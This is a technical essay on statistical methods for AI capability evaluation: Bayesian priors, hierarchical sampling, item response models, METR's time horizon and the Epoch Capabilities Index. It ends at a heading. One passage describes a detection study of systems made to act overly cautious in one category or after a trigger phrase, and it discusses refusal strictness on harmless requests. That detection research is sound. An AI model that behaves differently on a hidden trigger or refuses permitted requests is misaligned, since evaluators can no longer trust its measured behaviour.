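Whether simulating from the prior reveals a problem depends on which quantity the analyst plots. In HiBayES's first use case, the prior on the overall mean is wide, so the simulated success rates for a single domain range from roughly 10% to 90%, and a plot of them would look sensibly vague. A plot of the gap between the two domains would show that the simulated gaps are too small. When the overall rate is near 50%, half of them are smaller than 1.3 percentage points and 95% are smaller than about 8. Anyone who has seen a system do well on one benchmark and badly on another would reject this prior, and the observed gap was 37 points.

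Luettgau and colleagues recommend checking simulations from the priors, and their software, HiBayES, now includes this step. The documentation page *Checkers* lists a plot of prior simulations that the user must approve by eye. Another page, *Statistical Models*, offers exponential priors on the spreads for cases where the HalfNormal priors are too informative. The remaining uncertainty about the priors calls for a sensitivity analysis, in which the analyst fits the model under several reasonable priors and reports how the conclusions change. If a difference between two systems reverses or disappears when HalfNormal(0.1) is replaced with Exponential(1), the runs have not settled which system is better.

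### Why few groups are hard to sample

If the spread is small, all the group values must lie close to the common mean, but if it is large, they can lie far from it. The joint posterior over the spread and the group values is therefore shaped like a funnel, narrow where the spread is near zero and wide where it is large. Data from many groups usually rule out one end of the funnel, but with few groups both ends can remain plausible, and the sampler has to draw from both in the right proportions.

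Betancourt and Girolami (2013) explain why this is difficult in *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Hierarchical Models*. Simple random walks explore a funnel very slowly. After 2,500 iterations on a test funnel with 100 group values, neither of the two older samplers they tried had covered the range of values for the spread. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the family of methods that HiBayES uses, moves faster. It treats the current values as the position of a ball on a surface whose low points are the most probable values. The computer gives the ball a random push and uses the slope of the surface to follow its path in small steps.

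The steps must be short where the surface curves sharply. In a funnel with no data, where the group values have spread σ, the path becomes unstable if the step is longer than about 2σ. A step of 1 works when the spread is 1, but a spread of 0.01 requires steps below 0.02. Since the sampler normally fixes its step size after a warm-up period, it may move slowly through the wide part of the funnel or fail to enter the narrow part. If it fails to enter the narrow part, the draws contain too few small spreads, so the estimates are pooled too little. A divergence, which is a path that the computer could not follow accurately, is a warning sign of this problem.

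Rewriting the equations often helps. The centred form draws each group value directly:

θ_j ~ Normal(μ, σ)

The non-centred form draws a standard normal variable and then rescales it:

θ_j = μ + σ × z_j, with z_j ~ Normal(0, 1)

Both forms describe the same model. In the second, the sampler samples z_j, whose prior has the same width for every value of σ, so the funnel disappears when the data are weak. When the data are strong, they fix θ_j, so halving σ while μ stays the same requires z_j to double. *Incomplete Reparameterizations and Equivalent Metrics* (2019) points out that this creates another funnel.

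Betancourt and Girolami compared the two forms on a ten-dimensional model and found that the non-centred form became the more efficient of the two as the noise in the data grew. They add that when the centred form is best, each group often has enough data that partial pooling is hardly needed. It can be hard to choose between the forms in advance. *Posterior SBC* (2025) describes a case with 50 groups of five observations in which either form can fail, depending on how informative the data turn out to be.

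Real evaluations also tend to be uneven, with hundreds of questions on one benchmark and a dozen on another. *Sampling the Funnel* (2026) notes that such imbalance is typical of hierarchical data, and that using the same parametrization for every group may suit only some of them. Bindoff suggests using each group's prior fraction to decide how far to non-centre it. In his comparison on mixed data, this rule did about as well as the best single parametrization applied to all groups, but did not beat it when the funnel in the spread was the main obstacle to sampling. *A General Framework for the Parametrization of Hierarchical Models* (2007) gives a more favourable view of intermediate parametrizations in general, but acknowledges that they can be difficult to construct.

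HiBayES's second use case is non-centred at every level, while its first non-centres only the overall mean and leaves the two domain values centred. The first approach is reasonable with thousands of answers but is a poor template for an evaluation with ten runs per domain. A prior on the spread that is too tight creates a further risk. *Stacking for Non-mixing Bayesian Computations* (2020) reports that the posterior of a hierarchical model can have two separate peaks, usually when the data indicate a larger spread between groups than the prior does. A sampler can then stay at one peak and miss the other.

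### Diagnostics in the paper and the software

Luettgau and colleagues run four chains, which are independent copies of the sampler, each with 2,000 warm-up draws and 2,000 to 4,000 draws for the estimates. They look for four signs of trouble:

- There should be few divergences, and ideally none.
- R-hat, which compares the variation between chains with the variation within them, should be close to 1.
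- The effective sample size, the number of independent draws that would be equally informative, should be at least the number of draws per chain, which they give as 4,000.
- A plot of each chain's values should look like dense noise with no drift.

The HiBayES software now checks that R-hat is below 1.01, that the effective sample size is above 1,000 and that there are no divergences. It also computes BFMI, which flags chains whose random changes in momentum are too small to move them between regions of high and low probability density, a known weakness of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo in funnel-shaped distributions.

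None of these diagnostics compares the fitted model with the data, which is the purpose of posterior predictive checks. The paper's workflow diagram includes these checks in step 5, but its text says they are "not covered here". The software has since partly filled this gap. It plots 500 simulated datasets beside the observed results and prompts the user to approve the fit. However, according to HiBayES's *Getting Started*, users can turn off the interactive prompts and look at the plots after the runs have finished, and the package is still in development. The value of a visual check also depends heavily on whether the user plots something the model could get wrong, such as the number of tasks with no successes.

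### When one interval lies inside another

Luettgau and colleagues also propose a rule for comparing two systems by their 95% intervals. Under this rule, the systems perform differently if the intervals do not overlap, the result is inconclusive if they overlap partly, and the systems perform equally well if one interval lies entirely inside the other. The researchers see being able to reach this last conclusion as an advantage over significance tests, which cannot show that two systems are the same.

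The rule fails when runs are scarce. Suppose one system succeeds in 50 of 100 runs and another in 3 of 5. With a uniform prior, the first system's interval is about 0.40 to 0.60 and the second's is about 0.22 to 0.88. The first interval lies inside the second, so the two systems count as equivalent under the rule. Yet the posterior probability that their true rates differ by more than 10 percentage points is 64%. Running one system fewer times widens its interval and makes a verdict of equivalence easier to reach, when having less evidence should make it harder.

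A more direct method is to choose a margin that matters in practice and calculate the posterior probability that the difference lies within it. In this example, the probability for a margin of 10 points is 36%, far too low to call the systems equivalent. Working with the difference also helps to detect real gaps. If two estimates are independent and have equal standard errors, their 95% intervals stop overlapping only when the estimates are 3.9 standard errors apart, but the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero once they are 2.8 apart.

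### Priors learned from public results

An evaluator with a single new system can borrow information from evaluations that other people have already paid for. Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*, did this for a competition in which a program has to predict whether a system will succeed on items of a new benchmark. The program sees between 0 and 31 of the system's results on that benchmark. After s successes in n results, it predicts a success rate of

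(2m + s) / (2 + n)

This is the mean of a Beta posterior whose prior has mean m and carries the weight of two runs. The prior mean m is the same network's average success rate on public benchmarks, weighting each benchmark equally, or a global average of about 0.51 when the public data are too sparse. The prior table comes from 17.7 million public responses and covers 301 networks.

The competition scores predictions by the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, averaged over the different numbers of revealed results. Lower is better, and always predicting 0.5 scores 0.25. The team reports a score of 0.188 from its only online submission. The score was 0.2003 on a public set of 79 system-benchmark pairs, which the team had also used to develop the method.

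That set allows a test of what the public results contributed. When Ergun and colleagues replaced the learned means with 0.5 for every system, the score improved slightly, to 0.1996. This replacement gives the even prior, which has mean 0.5 and counts for two runs. With no results revealed, the learned prior scored 0.253, a little worse than always predicting 0.5. The test put the learned means at a disadvantage, because 46 of the 79 pairs had to use the global average once the related benchmarks were removed. Still, almost all the measured gain came from the new results.

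A badly chosen prior mean made the predictions worse, with the score rising to 0.242 when the mean was 0.1 for every system. The strength of the prior also mattered. With the learned means, a weight of two runs did best among the five tested. The score rose to 0.209 with a weight of eight, which is also the weight of Beta(4, 4), and to 0.229 with a weight of 32. Near a success rate of 50%, a spread of 0.1 on the logit scale equals a weight of about 400 runs. One system's success rates on different benchmarks evidently vary far more than HalfNormal(0.1) allows.

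### Placing a system among anchors

Another way to borrow strength is to identify which known systems a new one resembles. In *Confidence in Large Language Model Evaluation*, Xiao, Su and colleagues (2025) chose six OpenAI systems as anchors, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1, and ran each ten times on 50 questions. The anchors had average success rates from 14% to 82% and divide the capability scale into seven intervals, with one below the weakest anchor, five between anchors and one above the strongest.

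For each interval, the method assumes that a system's chance of answering a question is the average of the two neighbouring anchors' chances. If one neighbour answers a question in 40% of its runs and the other in 80%, the method gives a system between them a 60% chance. Multiplying these probabilities over all questions gives the likelihood of the new system's results. The prior for each interval is proportional to its width, and the posterior is a probability for each of the seven intervals. Unlike a plain success rate, the posterior depends on which questions the system answered. DeepSeek-V3-0324 and Qwen2.5-72B both scored 65% on 20 questions, but the method could still distinguish them.

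With all 50 questions, the method placed DeepSeek-R1 between o3-mini-high and o1. When Xiao and colleagues used only 20 questions, the most probable interval still had at least 65% of the probability for the five systems tested. With ten questions or fewer, that share fell below 50%. They had no independent ranking to check these placements against, so the percentages measure how concentrated the probability is, not how often the placements are right. Running the 20 questions ten times instead of once moved one of the five systems, Qwen2.5-72B, to a different interval.

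The calculation treats questions as independent once the interval is known, an assumption that Xiao and colleagues acknowledge may fail for related questions. It also assumes that the questions that are hard for the anchors are also hard for a new system. A system stronger than every anchor falls in the top interval, which has no real anchor above it, so the result would not measure how much stronger it is. The saving applies only to the new system, because the anchors needed 3,000 runs before the first comparison. That many runs is affordable for short questions but not for tasks that cost hundreds of dollars each.

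## The case for item response models with a common capability scale

Item response models can place systems that attempted different tasks on one scale, because they estimate the difficulty of the tasks along with the capability of the systems. Suppose system A succeeded in 70% of its runs on one set of tasks and system B in 50% of its runs on another. An older system, C, attempted both sets and succeeded in 73% of its runs on the first and 27% on the second. If the tasks within each set are equally hard, the Rasch model treats the logit of a system's success rate on a set as its capability minus the set's difficulty. The logits of C's two rates are 1 and −1, so the second set is 2 logits harder. With the first set at difficulty 0, A's capability is the logit of 0.7, or 0.85. B's capability is 2, because the logit of 0.5 is 0 and the second set has difficulty 2. B is therefore more capable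 than A despite its lower score. The model also predicts how each system would do on the set it didn't attempt, with B succeeding in 88% of runs on the first set and A in 24% on the second.

The comparison works because the ratio of the two systems' odds of success is the same on every task. Stanford AIMS Lab points out that an analyst can therefore estimate a system's capability from any subset of tasks with known difficulties, if the Rasch model fits the data.

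However, the comparison between A and B depends entirely on C. Suppose C's developer had trained it on tasks like those in the first set, and without that training C would have succeeded in only 60% of runs there. The true difficulty gap between the sets would then be 1.4 logits, and B's lead over A would shrink from 1.15 to 0.56 logits. Linking the sets through more systems would average out such effects, unless the systems share them.

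Evaluators often have little choice about the tasks. Hospitals cannot share patient data, so they test systems on different records, and security testers adjust their attacks to each system (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025, *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*). Old benchmarks also become too easy. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) first fits a model to all the questions in a domain, then re-estimates each system's capability using only the questions that at least one of the three strongest reference systems got wrong. The question parameters stay fixed from the first fit, so the new estimates share a scale.

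### One parameter or two

The Rasch model has one parameter per task, its difficulty. The two-parameter model, which Jo and Wilson use, adds the discrimination, a. With their b written as a × difficulty, the formula is:

logit(p) = a × (capability − difficulty)

In this form, the difficulty is the capability at which a system has an even chance of success. The chances for three tasks of difficulty 0 show the effect of discrimination:

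| Capability | a = 0.5 | a = 1 | a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 38% | 27% | 12% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 62% | 73% | 88% |
| 3 | 82% | 95% | 99.8% |

The information that one run provides about capability is a² × p × (1 − p). For a system of capability 0, one run at the task with a = 2 provides as much information as 16 runs at the task with a = 0.5. For a system of capability 3, the task with a = 0.5 is nearly four times as informative, because the system is almost certain to succeed at the task with a = 2. An evaluator who can run only a dozen tasks gains a lot from choosing ones with high a and difficulty near the system's capability, but needs a rough estimate of that capability first.

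When tasks differ in discrimination, which of two tasks is harder can also depend on the system's capability. For example, one task might have difficulty 0 and a = 2, and another difficulty 0.5 and a = 0.5. A system of capability −1 succeeds at the first in 12% of runs and at the second in 32%. For a system of capability 1, the rates are 88% and 56%. The first task is therefore harder for the weaker system, and the second is harder for the stronger one. Under the Rasch model, the order of difficulty is the same for all systems.

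The value of the extra parameter depends on the number of systems. Truong and colleagues fitted both models to 22 sets of questions answered by 172 systems in all. The two-parameter model predicted held-out answers no better than the Rasch model, which they think was probably because there were too few systems. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, favoured the two-parameter model using data from 192 systems and eight safety benchmarks. Their fitted discriminations varied about tenfold within every benchmark, and statistical tests rejected equal discriminations on all eight. The two findings are compatible because a dataset can be large enough to show that discriminations differ but too small to estimate each one precisely. With a dozen systems, the Rasch model is the safer choice.

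### Setting the zero and the unit

In the two-parameter model, both the zero and the unit of the scale are conventions. A capability of 1.5, a difficulty of 0.5 and a discrimination of 1 give a logit of 1. So do a capability of 15, a difficulty of 5 and a discrimination of 0.1. No amount of data can distinguish these versions, so the analyst has to choose a zero and a unit before a capability has a value.

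Many analysts give the capabilities a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of research and development work in computer science, instead sets one system, Kimi K2.7, to 0 and uses ten points per logit. These conventions don't affect predictions but do affect the reported uncertainty. If two systems' capability estimates are independent, each with a standard error of 0.3, and the analyst sets one system to 0, the other's standard error becomes 0.42 because it now describes the difference between the two systems.

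When each system has several capabilities, the axes can also rotate without changing the fit. *A Measurement Perspective on Benchmarking LLM-Generated Text Detectors using Item Response Theory* (2026) uses five latent dimensions and rotates them after fitting to make them easier to interpret.

A common scale also requires overlap. Without system C in the opening example, the analyst could add 3 to A's capability and to the difficulty of A's tasks, and every prediction would stay the same. The data would contain no information about whether A or B is more capable. A Bayesian fit would still produce an answer, but it would come entirely from the priors.

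### Four ways to fit the model

The obvious method is to find the capabilities and difficulties that together make the results most likely. However, *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) warns that this method's difficulty estimates don't converge on the true values as the number of systems grows, because every new system adds another unknown capability. Analysts use four other methods.

Marginal maximum likelihood averages over the capabilities instead of searching for them. It assumes that they follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and replaces the curve with a few weighted points. With three points, these lie at −1.73, 0 and 1.73 and have weights of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. An algorithm called expectation-maximization (EM) then alternates between two steps:

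1. For each system, multiply the weight of each point by the probability of the system's results at that capability, then rescale. A system whose only result is a success at a task of difficulty 0 gets weights of 0.05, 0.67 and 0.28.
2. Adjust each task's difficulty until the expected number of successes under these weights equals the observed number.

Once the difficulties stop changing, the analyst holds them fixed and estimates each system's capability.

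This method learns about a task only from the systems that attempted it. If every system succeeds, the best-fitting difficulty is minus infinity. If a task happens to separate the stronger systems perfectly from the weaker ones, the best-fitting discrimination is infinite. Truong and colleagues dropped questions that fewer than 30 systems had attempted or on which every system had the same result. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues added priors that discourage extreme values. To test the priors, they split the systems in half, fitted the model to each half, and took the 25 questions with the highest discrimination in the first fit. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, these questions kept only 28% of their discrimination in the second fit without the priors, but 68% with them. Even with these measures, treating difficulties estimated from only a few systems as known makes the intervals for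 capability too narrow.

MCMC avoids that weakness by sampling the capabilities, difficulties and discriminations jointly, so the capability estimates reflect uncertainty about the tasks. In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) used it to fit a two-parameter model with hierarchical priors to a table with results in 51% of its cells. The priors keep the estimates reasonable for tasks that few systems have attempted, so MCMC suits small tables if the analyst can defend the priors. Even so, Liu and colleagues left out CyBench tasks that no system had solved, because their difficulty estimates would be unreliable. The main drawback of MCMC is that it is slow on large tables. A two-parameter model of all 5,255 questions and 192 systems in Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' suite would have 10,702 unknowns to sample.

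Variational inference replaces the random walk with an optimization. The analyst chooses a simple family of distributions, often an independent bell curve for each unknown, and the computer adjusts the centres and widths to match the posterior as closely as possible. The method can process the data in random batches, so it can handle very large tables. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* applies it to 1,000 systems and 14,042 exam questions, about 14 million results. Question difficulties estimated separately from two random groups of 500 systems had a correlation of 0.99.

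No agent benchmark has 500 systems per task, so this stability doesn't carry over to small evaluations. With few systems, the errors in capability and difficulty are strongly correlated, because raising all the capabilities and difficulties together barely changes the predictions. Independent normal distributions can't represent that correlation, so they tend to be too narrow.

Neural estimators do most of their computation before the evaluation. The analyst draws capabilities and difficulties from the prior, simulates a table of results, and repeats this many thousands of times, then trains a neural network to map a table to its parameters or to an approximate posterior. The trained network can analyse a real table almost instantly. Training requires no data from real systems, which suits small evaluations, but the simulated tables must resemble the real one in size, in which cells are empty,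 and in how results vary between runs. If repeated runs are independent in the simulations but not in reality, the network may give confident but wrong answers.

### METR's time horizon

The opening example used a third system to find out how hard the tasks were. METR uses people instead. In a research note for METR (2026), Barry describes a suite of about 230 tasks, mostly software work, in about 80 families of similar tasks. Each task has a length, which is the time it takes a skilled person. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that 29% of the lengths are expert estimates because valid timings were unavailable. Each system usually attempts each task eight times, and its chance of success at a task of length t is

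logit(p) = β × (log h − log t)

This is a two-parameter model in which log t is the difficulty and log h is the capability, except that the slope β varies by system instead of by task. When t equals h, the logit is zero and the system succeeds in half its runs, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). The table shows two invented systems that both have a 50% horizon of one hour.

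| | β = 1 | β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success at a 15-minute task | 80% | 70% |
| Chance of success at a 4-hour task | 20% | 30% |
| 80% time horizon | 15 minutes | 6 minutes |

METR fits h and β by maximum likelihood, weighting each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of nine tasks counts as much as three unrelated tasks. It computes the intervals by resampling families, then tasks within them, then attempts. Because the human times are fixed in advance, METR can estimate a system's horizon from that system's results alone, which is a big advantage when few systems are available.

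Barry also tried a single slope for all systems. To compare the two versions, he repeatedly left out one system's results on one family of tasks, refitted the curve and predicted them. The predictions improved as he pulled the slopes closer to their average, and a single common slope did best of the versions he tried. Estimating a separate slope for each system apparently added more noise than information. With a common slope, each new system adds only one unknown, and a system with a longer horizon has a higher predicted success rate at every task length.

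Nguyen and Fithian separate what the horizon means from how METR estimates it. They define the 50% horizon as the human time at which a system's average success rate, across tasks of that length in some population, is one half. This definition requires only that success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. METR's estimate also assumes that the logit of success is linear in log time, an assumption they relax in a reanalysis of METR's data.

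A horizon of one hour refers to the time a human needs for a task, and the system itself may take minutes or days. Another METR (2026) note warns against reading the horizon as how long a system can work on its own.

In *BRIDGE*, Liu and colleagues estimated task difficulties from the systems' results, without using human times, and then compared the difficulties with the logarithm of the human times for METR's tasks. A straight line explained 81% of the variance, and each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time. This supports METR's use of human time as a measure of difficulty, and it lets Liu and colleagues estimate times for tasks that nobody has timed. To fit their model, however, they reduced METR's repeated runs to a single result, counting a task as solved if at least half the runs succeeded. This discarded information on how consistently a system succeeds,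 because four successes in eight runs counted the same as eight.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Developers often publish only one score per benchmark, not the results for each question. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, is designed for such data. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give the formula for the expected score of a system on a benchmark:

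logit(score) = slope × (capability − difficulty)

The slope and difficulty now describe a whole benchmark, and the slope reflects how widely its questions vary in difficulty. In the original fit, GPT-4 had a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 had 2.65. On an invented benchmark with difficulty 2 and slope 3, the expected score would be 23% for GPT-4 and 88% for GPT-5.

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 systems on 38 benchmarks, so about four fifths of the table was empty. They left out systems with results on three or fewer benchmarks so that the rest overlapped. They set the scale's zero and unit by giving WinoGrande, an older language test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. They chose the remaining 253 parameters, about one for every five scores, to minimise the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty on large parameters. The mean squared error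 was 0.0098, so predictions typically missed by about ten percentage points. A straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fitted about as well.

Some of the prediction errors had a pattern, with several Claude systems doing better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Ho and colleagues therefore expect statistical models with several capabilities per system to be worth building. They also acknowledge that splitting a benchmark arbitrarily into two similar halves would double its influence on the result.

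Ho and colleagues tested on synthetic data whether their method could detect a sudden acceleration in AI progress. In each simulation, they gave systems capabilities that rose steadily until a chosen date and faster afterwards, generated benchmark scores, and kept only a quarter of the possible pairs of system and benchmark. They then fitted the formula, drew a trend line with one bend through the strongest systems, and checked whether the slope increased by more than a set threshold. With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of the rate within two to three months if all systems accelerated. But when there was no acceleration, it falsely reported an acceleration in 38% of cases on average. In the real data, the rate rose 1.95-fold in the spring of 2024, slightly less than the twofold threshold. Given the false alarm rate, this result alone is weak evidence of an acceleration. The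 simulated scores also came from the same basic formula they fitted, so the test did not check how the method performs when the formula is wrong.

Epoch AI has since changed the method. Its *Methodology* describes a Bayesian model in which scores follow a Beta distribution around the expected score. Each benchmark has its own spread, σ, and a score with expected value μ has a standard deviation of 2σ × √(μ(1 − μ)). If σ is 0.05, the standard deviation is 5 percentage points for an expected score of 50% and 2.2 points for 95%. The model allows for differences that capability and difficulty don't explain, but it assumes that they are equally large for all systems with the same expected score on a benchmark, even if some systems are more erratic than others. The slopes and spreads have hierarchical priors, while the priors on capability and difficulty are wide and flat.

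After fitting, Epoch AI rescales every posterior draw so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. These two scores therefore have no uncertainty, and the interval for any other system describes its position relative to them. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that a score has no meaning by itself, although differences between scores do. When the index was launched, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon.

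Score selection is another source of distortion in the data. *Frontier Lag* (2026) notes that the index uses a system's highest score on each benchmark across settings such as the amount of reasoning. A system tested in many settings has more chances to get a lucky high score, and using only the maximum hides the variation among its results.

A separate dataset supports the index's overall ranking. *Messier* (2026) fits a Rasch model to results on individual tasks from many benchmarks, and its capability estimates have a rank correlation of 0.84 with ECI values across 74 systems. This is encouraging, though a high correlation is easier to reach across systems that range from weak to very strong than among close competitors.

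*FrontierCS 2* adapts the index to a small set of agents and takes two observations from each run: which of the task's metrics the agent improved on compared with a human reference solution, and how far its final score was above or below the reference. The model also has a term for how far each run was above or below the agent's usual level, so two observations from one bad run don't count as independent evidence of low capability. The model ranks the agents in almost the same order as pass rate does. When all systems attempt the same tasks, as they usually do within a benchmark, the common scale adds little to the ranking.

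### Predicting difficulty from the task

An evaluator who has run only a few systems on new tasks cannot estimate the tasks' difficulties well from the results. Truong and colleagues propose predicting difficulties from the text of the questions. A language model converts each question into a list of numbers, and a second function converts the list into a difficulty. They fit this function with the EM algorithm described above, except that the second step adjusts the function instead of the individual difficulties. The function can then estimate a new question's difficulty without any system answering it. They call this amortised calibration, because the work of fitting the function is spread over all later questions.

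Truong and colleagues used data covering 217,268 questions. On held-out results, an ordinary Rasch model predicted a higher chance of success for a randomly chosen correct answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one 83% of the time. Much of this accuracy came from the question difficulties, so predicting them is valuable. Truong and colleagues report that amortised calibration performed about as well as traditional calibration while using far fewer resources. They also trained a network to write new questions of a requested difficulty.

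Errors in predicted difficulty matter more when an evaluation has few tasks. If the predicted difficulties of 12 tasks have independent errors of about 1 logit each, the capability estimate is off by roughly 0.3 logits even with unlimited runs. Shared errors are worse because they don't average out. If all the new tasks are 1 logit harder than predicted from their text, the capability estimate is 1 logit too low.

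*Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden et al., 2023) developed another approach, which describes what each task demands. Suppose an agent has to fetch a reward at the end of a long path. It succeeds in nine of ten tasks in which the reward stays in view, but in only two of ten in which the reward disappears behind a wall. The overall success rate of 55% doesn't show this difference. The path is equally long in both cases, so the likely problem is object permanence, the understanding that hidden objects still exist. If success requires both navigation and object permanence, and the two work independently, the agent's success rate for object permanence alone is about 0.2 / 0.9, or 22%.

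Burden and colleagues' measurement layouts are hierarchical Bayesian networks that link each task's demands to several capabilities and to the chance of success. METR's human time can be seen as a single demand of this kind. Because the demands come from annotations rather than other systems' results, the analyst can study one system alone. But the analyst has to specify how the capabilities combine, and the demands must vary separately across tasks. For example, if the reward were hidden only on the longest paths, the analyst could not tell poor navigation from a lack of object permanence.

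### Three abilities from 75 questions

Once an evaluator knows the parameters of many questions, a few of those questions may be enough to estimate a new system's ability. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this on eight safety benchmarks, which cover refusing harmful requests, answering harmless ones that look harmful, and telling the truth. They first estimated a separate ability for each system on each benchmark, then used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities that explain the correlations among measurements.

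A single factor explained 47% of the variance in the abilities, and three explained 77%. The three factors were labeled refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Systems that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so averaging all eight benchmarks would partly cancel out the differences between systems.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* then built a fixed 25-question test for each of the three abilities, using questions that are informative across the range of systems. It used three quarters of the systems to choose the questions and the rest to check them, and repeated this for 20 random splits. Together the tests have 75 questions, less than 2% of the suite. According to the paper's summary, their ability estimates were within about 5% of a standard deviation of those from the full suite, closer than estimates from random sets of the same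 size. Adaptive tests, which choose each question based on the answers so far, needed even fewer questions. For several individual benchmarks, about ten selected questions estimated the full score with 18% to 34% less error than ten random ones.

The fitted parameters also show which answers to expect from a system of a given ability, so an evaluator can notice when a system's results don't fit. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instructed systems to be as cautious as possible, either in one category of harm or when a trigger phrase appeared. With a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of normal systems, a check for improbable patterns of answers caught 90% of the systems that were cautious in one category and 97% of those that were cautious after a trigger phrase. The check worked less well when a system was cautious on every question, because its answers looked like those of an ordinary system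 with a different ability.

Before systems could be tested on only 75 questions, the parameters had to be estimated from close to a million answers, given by up to 192 systems to more than 5,000 questions. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues advise recalibrating for new settings and future systems. Few evaluators could collect this much data for agent tasks. The study also collected only one answer per question from each system, at temperature zero, so its results don't measure how much a system's estimated ability would change if it took the same 75 questions again.

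## Whether repeated runs count as separate evidence

Five runs of the same task count as five pieces of evidence about an agent's success rate on that task, but they may count as little more than one about its capability across tasks. For example, an agent that fixes the same bug in all five runs can evidently fix that bug. The runs show much less about whether it can fix other bugs, because whatever made this one easy for it was present every time.

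### Three sources of variation

One system's results can depart from what its capability and the task's difficulty predict for three reasons. The system makes chance choices during a run, so it may find a good approach once and miss it the next time. It may also have strengths and weaknesses on particular tasks, for instance because it knows one software library much better than another. Finally, its results depend on the prompt and the scaffold, which evaluators usually keep the same throughout. The last two change the chance of success itself, so the formula needs two more terms:

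logit(p) = capability − difficulty + task-specific strength + effect of prompt and scaffold

Suppose a system's capability equals the task's difficulty, so the basic formula gives a 50% chance of success. If the system knows the library well, which adds 2 logits, the chance rises to 88%. If the prompt also leaves out a useful detail, which subtracts 1 logit, the chance falls to 73%. Every run at this task with this prompt has the same 73% chance, so repeating the run averages out only the luck within each run.

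Fifty runs would measure the 73% to within about 6 percentage points, but they would not show that the basic formula predicts 50%. If the task-specific strengths have a standard deviation of 2 logits, a capability estimated from 12 tasks will typically be off by about 0.6 logits, even with unlimited runs of each task and known task difficulties. Adding new tasks reduces this error, but it doesn't reduce the effect of the prompt if the evaluator uses the same wording for all of them.

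### The beta-binomial model

The beta-binomial model describes this situation for one system with two assumptions. Each task has its own chance of success, p, which comes from a Beta distribution, and the runs at a task are independent once p is known:

p ~ Beta(μφ, (1 − μ)φ)

successes in n runs ~ Binomial(n, p)

Here μ is the average success rate over all tasks of this kind, and φ sets how closely the tasks' rates cluster around it. The variance of p is μ(1 − μ) / (φ + 1).

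To an analyst who doesn't know p, two runs at the same task are correlated, because a success in the first suggests that p is high. Both runs succeed with probability p², which averages to the mean of p² over tasks. Two runs at different tasks both succeed with probability μ². The difference between these two probabilities is the variance of p, and it is also the covariance of two runs at one task. Dividing it by the variance of a single run, μ(1 − μ), gives the correlation:

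ρ = 1 / (φ + 1)

If ρ is 0, every task has the same chance of success. If ρ is 1, the system always succeeds at some tasks and always fails at the others, so a second run on the same tasks adds no evidence.

The variance of the number of successes in n runs at one task is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances:

nμ(1 − μ) + n(n − 1)ρμ(1 − μ) = nμ(1 − μ) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The first part of the right-hand side is the ordinary binomial variance, so correlation multiplies the variance by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. For estimating μ, n runs on one task give as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) runs on separate tasks. This number approaches 1/ρ as n grows and never exceeds it.

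### Sixty runs worth about fifteen

In the invented dataset of 12 tasks with five runs each, the best-fitting symmetric prior was Beta(0.17, 0.17), which gives a φ of 0.34 and a ρ of about 0.75. A direct count gives nearly the same ρ. Both runs succeed in 43% of all same-task pairs, whereas independent runs with a 50% success rate would both succeed in 25%. Dividing the difference of 0.18 by 0.25 gives 0.73.

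With ρ at 0.75, the variance factor for five runs is 1 + 4 × 0.75, or 4. Each task's five runs are therefore equivalent to 1.25 independent runs, and all 60 runs to 15. The standard error of the average success rate is √(0.25 / 15), or 0.129, almost the same as the clustered standard error for these data. Twelve tasks are too few to estimate ρ precisely. Priors that fit the counts reasonably well give values of ρ from 0.48 to 0.93, which makes the 60 runs equivalent to between 13 and 21 independent runs.

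The remaining four runs per task bought very little information about the average. One run at each task would have been worth 12 independent runs, and unlimited runs would be worth 16. Spreading the 60 runs over more tasks would have helped much more:

| Design | Variance factor | Equivalent independent runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 tasks, 5 runs each | 4 | 15 | 0.129 |
| 20 tasks, 3 runs each | 2.5 | 24 | 0.102 |
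| 30 tasks, 2 runs each | 1.75 | 34 | 0.085 |
| 60 tasks, 1 run each | 1 | 60 | 0.065 |

But the last design, with one run per task, can't distinguish a system that always solves the same half of the tasks from one that solves every task half the time. These systems would be very different to work with. Two runs per task are enough to tell them apart, because the first system would get the same result twice on every task, and the second on only about half of them.

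New tasks also cost money to write and test. If ρ is 0.75, running every task a second time is better value than adding tasks only when preparing a new task costs more than six times as much as a run. Five runs per task is the best choice when preparing a task costs between 60 and 90 times as much as a run. The ratio can be that high when runs are cheap and experts build each task by hand, but this is unlikely when a single run costs hundreds of dollars.

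The correlation of 0.75 reflects every reason the system's success rate differs between tasks, including that some tasks are hard for every system. Results from one system can't separate general difficulty from that system's own weaknesses. If other systems also fail tasks 6 to 9, an item response model attributes those failures to difficulty, and the remaining correlation is lower. That lower correlation is the relevant one for comparing two systems on the same tasks, because the shared difficulty largely cancels out.

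### Unanimous results in METR's data

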